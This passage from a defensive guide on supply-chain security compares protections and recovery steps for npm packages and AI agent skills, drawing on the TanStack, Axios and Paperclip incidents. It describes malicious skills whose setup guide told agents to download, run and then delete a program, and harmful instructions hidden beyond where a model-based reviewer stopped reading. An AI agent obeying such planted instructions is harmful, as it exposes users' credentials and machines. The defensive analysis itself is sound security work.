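| TanStack | Correct | Matches the malicious package | Valid, from the real workflow | New content |
| Axios | Correct | Matches the malicious package | None | New content, and provenance that has disappeared |
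| Repository takeover | Correct | Often none | The new owner's, if any | New content, and a new repository ID or key |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Correct for the copy | Often none | The attacker's, if any | New content |

More anchors wouldn't help in the TanStack and Paperclip cases, because they would carry the same genuine values. Pinning approved digests gives a team some protection, because none of these releases would reach it until a reviewer had accepted the new version. Beyond that, the protection depends on how well the reviewer judges the new version.

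### Which remedy answers which case

| Remedy | TanStack | Axios | Repository takeover | Copied Paperclip skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Stops it | Stops it if the second person uses another computer | Stops it for clients that saved the approvers' keys | No help |
| Source-review attestation | No help, because the source was clean | Stops it if clients refuse releases without one | No help, because the new owner can make one | No help |
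| Independent rebuilding | Reveals the change | Reveals the change | No help | No help with the skills, but would expose the second PyPI package |
| Three-day wait | Stops it | Stops it | Helps only if someone notices in time | No help, because discovery took three weeks |
| Content review | Helps if someone opens the released package | Helps, because a new dependency is visible | Helps if the harm is visible in the files | Helps if someone reads the setup guide |
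| Limits on the agent | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |

#### Two-person approval

TanStack's postmortem notes that seven people could publish its packages, which gave an attacker seven accounts to try. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their credentials, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least one of them is

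1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

If every release needs approval from two of the seven, the attacker has to get at least two, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99⁷ − 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.2%

The real benefit may be smaller, because attackers who can deceive one maintainer with a fake company may try the same trick on the others.

A client can enforce the rule itself if its lockfile lists the approvers:

```yaml
pdf-form:
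  approvers: [<Ana's key>, <Ben's key>, <Chloe's key>]
  signatures_required: 2
```

The client must count signatures from different keys, or a thief with one stolen key could sign twice. Requiring two of three keys also lets the project continue if one person loses theirs. Each approver should compute the digest on their own computer and read the changes, because a second signature adds little if the signer hasn't checked what they are signing.

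In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, an optional setting that keeps a new version unpublished until someone approves it with a second login factor. GitHub says this separates the workflow's credentials from the power to publish. It would have stopped the TanStack attacker, who had only the workflow's token. But one maintainer can approve a version alone, so it might not have stopped the Axios attackers if they could also use the second factor.

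None of this restrains a dishonest publisher. The person behind the Paperclip copies could have created three keys and approved every release twice.

#### Source-review attestations

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which defines signed records of how a commit entered a repository. These records show who was involved, whether the repository required a review, and whether the commit met that requirement. They are a good defense against an intruder who adds a commit with a stolen token, as in the Amazon Q case.

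Source attestations wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because both release runs started from ordinary fixes that a maintainer had merged, and the malicious code was never part of the main branch. A client that required both a source attestation and build provenance would have refused the Axios releases, which had no provenance. An attacker who controls two accounts in a project can approve their own change, so the attestation should name the reviewer, and clients should know who is allowed to review.

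#### Independent rebuilding

A rebuilder is a separate organisation that builds packages from the same source on its own machines. If its result differs from the published package, someone may have tampered with the original build. This comparison works only if untampered builds of the same source produce identical files. SLSA adds that users can install the rebuilder's copy instead to avoid any problem in the publisher's build. A rebuild of TanStack would have lacked the attacker's files, and a rebuild of Axios from its repository would have lacked the new dependency.

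Rebuilding can add much less for plain-text skills. Nesbitt observes that the skill users install is usually identical to the files in the repository, so there is no build to repeat. Scripts seldom change this, because most are in Python or another language that needs no compiling. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, but in only 12% to 16% of the skills from their other three sources.

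An independent party can still do some useful work:

- It can compare each packaged release with its commit, so that users don't all have to.
- It can fetch the skill from another network and record the digest and date. This would expose a host that sends one customer a special version, or an owner who moves a version tag.
- It can rebuild any parts that a program generated, such as a compressed script or a reference file assembled from other documents.

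If a language model wrote part of the skill during the release, a second run will probably produce different wording, so the author should commit the finished text for others to compare. If the harmful sentence is already in the source, as in the Paperclip setup guide, everyone who rebuilds the skill will reproduce it.

#### A waiting period

Many malicious packages survive for only a short time, so a client that waits a few days before accepting a new version will miss them:

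| Attack | Time until someone noticed | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 20 to 30 minutes | Some hours later |
| Axios | About 40 minutes | After about 3 hours |
| Two packages on PyPI | Less than 2 hours and less than 1 hour | PyPI recorded no more downloads after 26 July |
| Copied Paperclip skills | About 3 weeks | Within 12 hours of the report |

Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, unless it is a security update. Nesbitt writes that such delays aren't yet common for skills, so the first person to install a bad version is in effect testing it.

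Waiting can work even if everyone does it, because outside researchers examine new releases whether or not anyone has installed them. Such researchers, not victims, reported the TanStack and PyPI packages. Skills get less of this attention, as the three weeks for Paperclip suggest. Until that improves, a three-day wait protects a team's npm packages better than its skills.

The client should count the days from when it or the registry first received the bytes, not from the date in a Git commit, which the author can set to anything. An exception for security fixes should require an advisory from someone other than the publisher, because otherwise an attacker can label the malicious version a security fix.

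#### Content review

Review is the main defence against a publisher who was never honest. Anyone who compared the Paperclip skills before and after 11 July would have seen a new file with instructions for the agent to download a program and run it immediately.

Automatic scanners have trouble identifying malicious skills. Holzbauer and colleagues report that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on a third marketplace. When the researchers compared flagged skills with the repositories they came from, only 15 of 2,887 skill-repository pairs still looked suspicious. A team that blocked every flagged skill would lose many useful ones.

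A skill's surrounding project can also be misleading. The Paperclip attacker copied the entire genuine repository, so the skills fit perfectly with the rest of the project, although the new account and short history might have been warning signs. Scanners also miss harmful instructions. Nesbitt describes a study in which attackers placed them beyond the point where a model-based reviewer stopped reading, and most of these skills passed. A scanner should reject any file it can't read in full.

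#### Limits on what the agent may do

Limiting what an agent can access helps even when nobody has noticed the attack. On a Mac or Linux computer, the Paperclip malware looked for credentials in 127 places, 71 in the user's home folder and 56 in the current project. Restricting the agent to the project folder would have protected the credentials in the home folder. The places searched in the project included files where developers often store passwords for databases and cloud services, so a team should also keep such passwords out of the project and let the agent connect only to approved addresses.

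npm is adding a limit of its own. GitHub announced in June that version 12 would stop packages from running scripts during installation unless the user has approved them. Both the TanStack and the Axios malware ran in this way. The change doesn't affect a skill that tells the agent to run a command, so the client still needs its own rule for that.

### Recover from a bad release

Suppose a thief has taken over the PDF-form author's computer and released a malicious version 1.2.1. The author and the other maintainers should:

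1. Disconnect the infected computer and pause the release workflow.
2. Revoke every credential that the thief could have reached, working from a clean computer.
3. Tell users which versions are bad, through more than one route.
4. Help users find the installed copies.
5. Restore a version that matches a copy saved before the attack.
6. Replace the keys and anchors that the thief could have used or changed.

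Disconnecting the affected machine comes before revoking its tokens because the TanStack malware could do damage when a victim revoked a stolen token, according to Security Boulevard (2026). Disconnecting should take only minutes, because a thief can use the stolen credentials from another machine in the meantime.

#### Revoke everything within reach

Grafana Labs changed its credentials on the day of the TanStack attack and believed it had found them all, but it had missed one. Three days later an attacker used that credential to start copying the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. In a second, much larger clean-up, Grafana suspended all its GitHub applications, audited 280 of them and scanned 1,200 repositories. An outside investigation found no evidence that the attacker had altered code delivered to users.

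It is safer to start with every credential the infected computer or workflow could read, and rule some out only with evidence, than to pick out the suspicious ones, which is easy to get wrong under pressure. GitHub now lets administrators revoke all of one user's credentials at once.

At least two people must be able to revoke access. The second Axios maintainer couldn't lock out the stolen account or stop the attackers from undoing repairs, because that account had more rights than the maintainer's own.

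#### Warn people where the thief can't delete it

The Axios attackers deleted the first warnings users posted on the project's GitHub page. A publisher should set up another channel for warnings in advance, such as a mailing list or a page under a different login, and should report any compromised release to the registry immediately.

The warning should list exact version numbers and digests in a form that programs can read. *MAL-2026-3478* (2026), in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists the versions of one affected TanStack package this way. Skills often have no reliable version number, so the digest matters more. Zenity published digests of the malicious Paperclip skill archives, along with the addresses the malware contacted.

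#### Find and clean the installations

Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from anyone's computer. TechRadar reported that people who had installed the copied skills would have to delete them by hand, and Zenity warns that copies may survive in other repositories. Nesbitt says that some registries can only hide everything a publisher owns. Registries should be able to withdraw one version, remove one skill or ban an account separately, so that responding to a stolen login doesn't also remove the maintainer's good work.

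A team with an inventory can search its lockfiles for the bad digest. It also needs to search the lockfiles' history, because a computer may have run version 1.2.1 on Tuesday and replaced it on Wednesday. The files on disk may not show that malware ran, because it can remove its traces. The Paperclip instructions, for example, told agents to delete the downloaded program after running it. Zenity advises defenders to also search their network logs for requests to the attacker's addresses.

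Deleting the bad version isn't enough if it has already run. Appwrite recommends treating the machine as compromised and working in this order: isolate it, replace its credentials from a clean machine, review the logs for unexpected releases, clear the package caches, reinstall clean versions, and rebuild the build servers from clean images. OpenAI found the TanStack malware on two employees' devices, isolated them, ended login sessions and replaced credentials. It reported no evidence of access to user data, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*.

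The team then needs a version to go back to. For Axios, CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* named 1.14.0 and 0.30.3. Clients that reject older versions will need the same content under a higher version number.

A dishonest publisher won't do any of this, so the registry has to remove the skill, and each team has to block the publisher's name, key and known digests in its own clients. Before blocking them, the team should save a copy of the skill where no agent can load it, because investigators may need it after the original is gone.

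#### Replace the anchors

After a signing key is stolen, the publisher should change the passwords for the website, DNS and registry accounts before posting a new key on them. Otherwise the thief can replace the new key too. A signature from the old key can't prove that the new one is genuine, because the thief can also sign with the old key. It is better to prepare a recovery key in advance, keep it offline, give clients its public half, and use it only to sign replacements for the everyday key. Requiring two of three maintainers to approve a new key also works.

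Sigstore users may have no key to replace. TanStack's good and bad releases have the same workflow identity, so a client that rejected that identity would reject both. In such a case, the publisher should fix the workflow and ask clients to reject the bad releases by digest.

### Signatures made before the theft

When a publisher revokes a stolen key, clients must decide whether to trust older releases signed with it. A client that rejects the key, as SchemaPin's list of revoked keys requires, will reject the good releases too. To tell the good releases from the thief's, a client needs outside evidence of when each signature existed, such as a log entry or a trusted timestamp. A date inside the signed file isn't enough, because the thief can write any date there.

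The author then has to decide when the theft could first have happened. Suppose the author discovers the malicious release on 20 June and finds that the computer may have been infected at any time since 1 June:

| Version | Log entry | What clients should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.0 | 10 April | Accept it, because the signature is older than any possible theft |
| 1.2.0 | 5 June | Refuse it until the author has compared it with a clean copy and signed its digest with the new key |
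| 1.2.1 | 18 June | Refuse it permanently |

The cut-off should be the earliest date the theft could have happened. In the Axios case, the attackers first approached the maintainer about two weeks before they released anything, so a cut-off on the release date could have been too late.

Without a log or timestamps, the author can't show which signatures predate the compromise. The remaining option is to check every release still in use against clean copies and publish one list of good digests, signed with the new key. Teams that reviewed version 1.2.0 themselves can keep using it in the meantime, because they approved its content rather than relying on the author's key.

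### Clients that are offline

An offline laptop can't receive notice that a key or release is no longer good. It also can't download the malicious version, so the danger comes from files already on it or files that someone brings on a memory stick.

The publisher or the team can limit how long clients trust a bad release by issuing a signed status list that expires. The list contains a serial number, the revoked keys, the bad digests and an expiry date. If each list is valid for seven days, a client that goes offline just before a theft is discovered will trust the bad release for at most another week. A shorter period reduces this risk but interrupts honest users who travel or work in places with poor connections.

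The response to an expired list can depend on what the skill can do. A text-only style guide could continue with a warning, but a skill that can use credentials or publish releases should stop until the client has a new list.

For permanently isolated networks, each batch of updates should include a current status list signed by someone other than the skill's publisher. The client should process the list before it opens anything else in the batch, and refuse the batch if the list is missing, has expired or has a lower serial number than the last one it received. It should then check the skills already installed against the list, since one of them may be a version the publisher has withdrawn.
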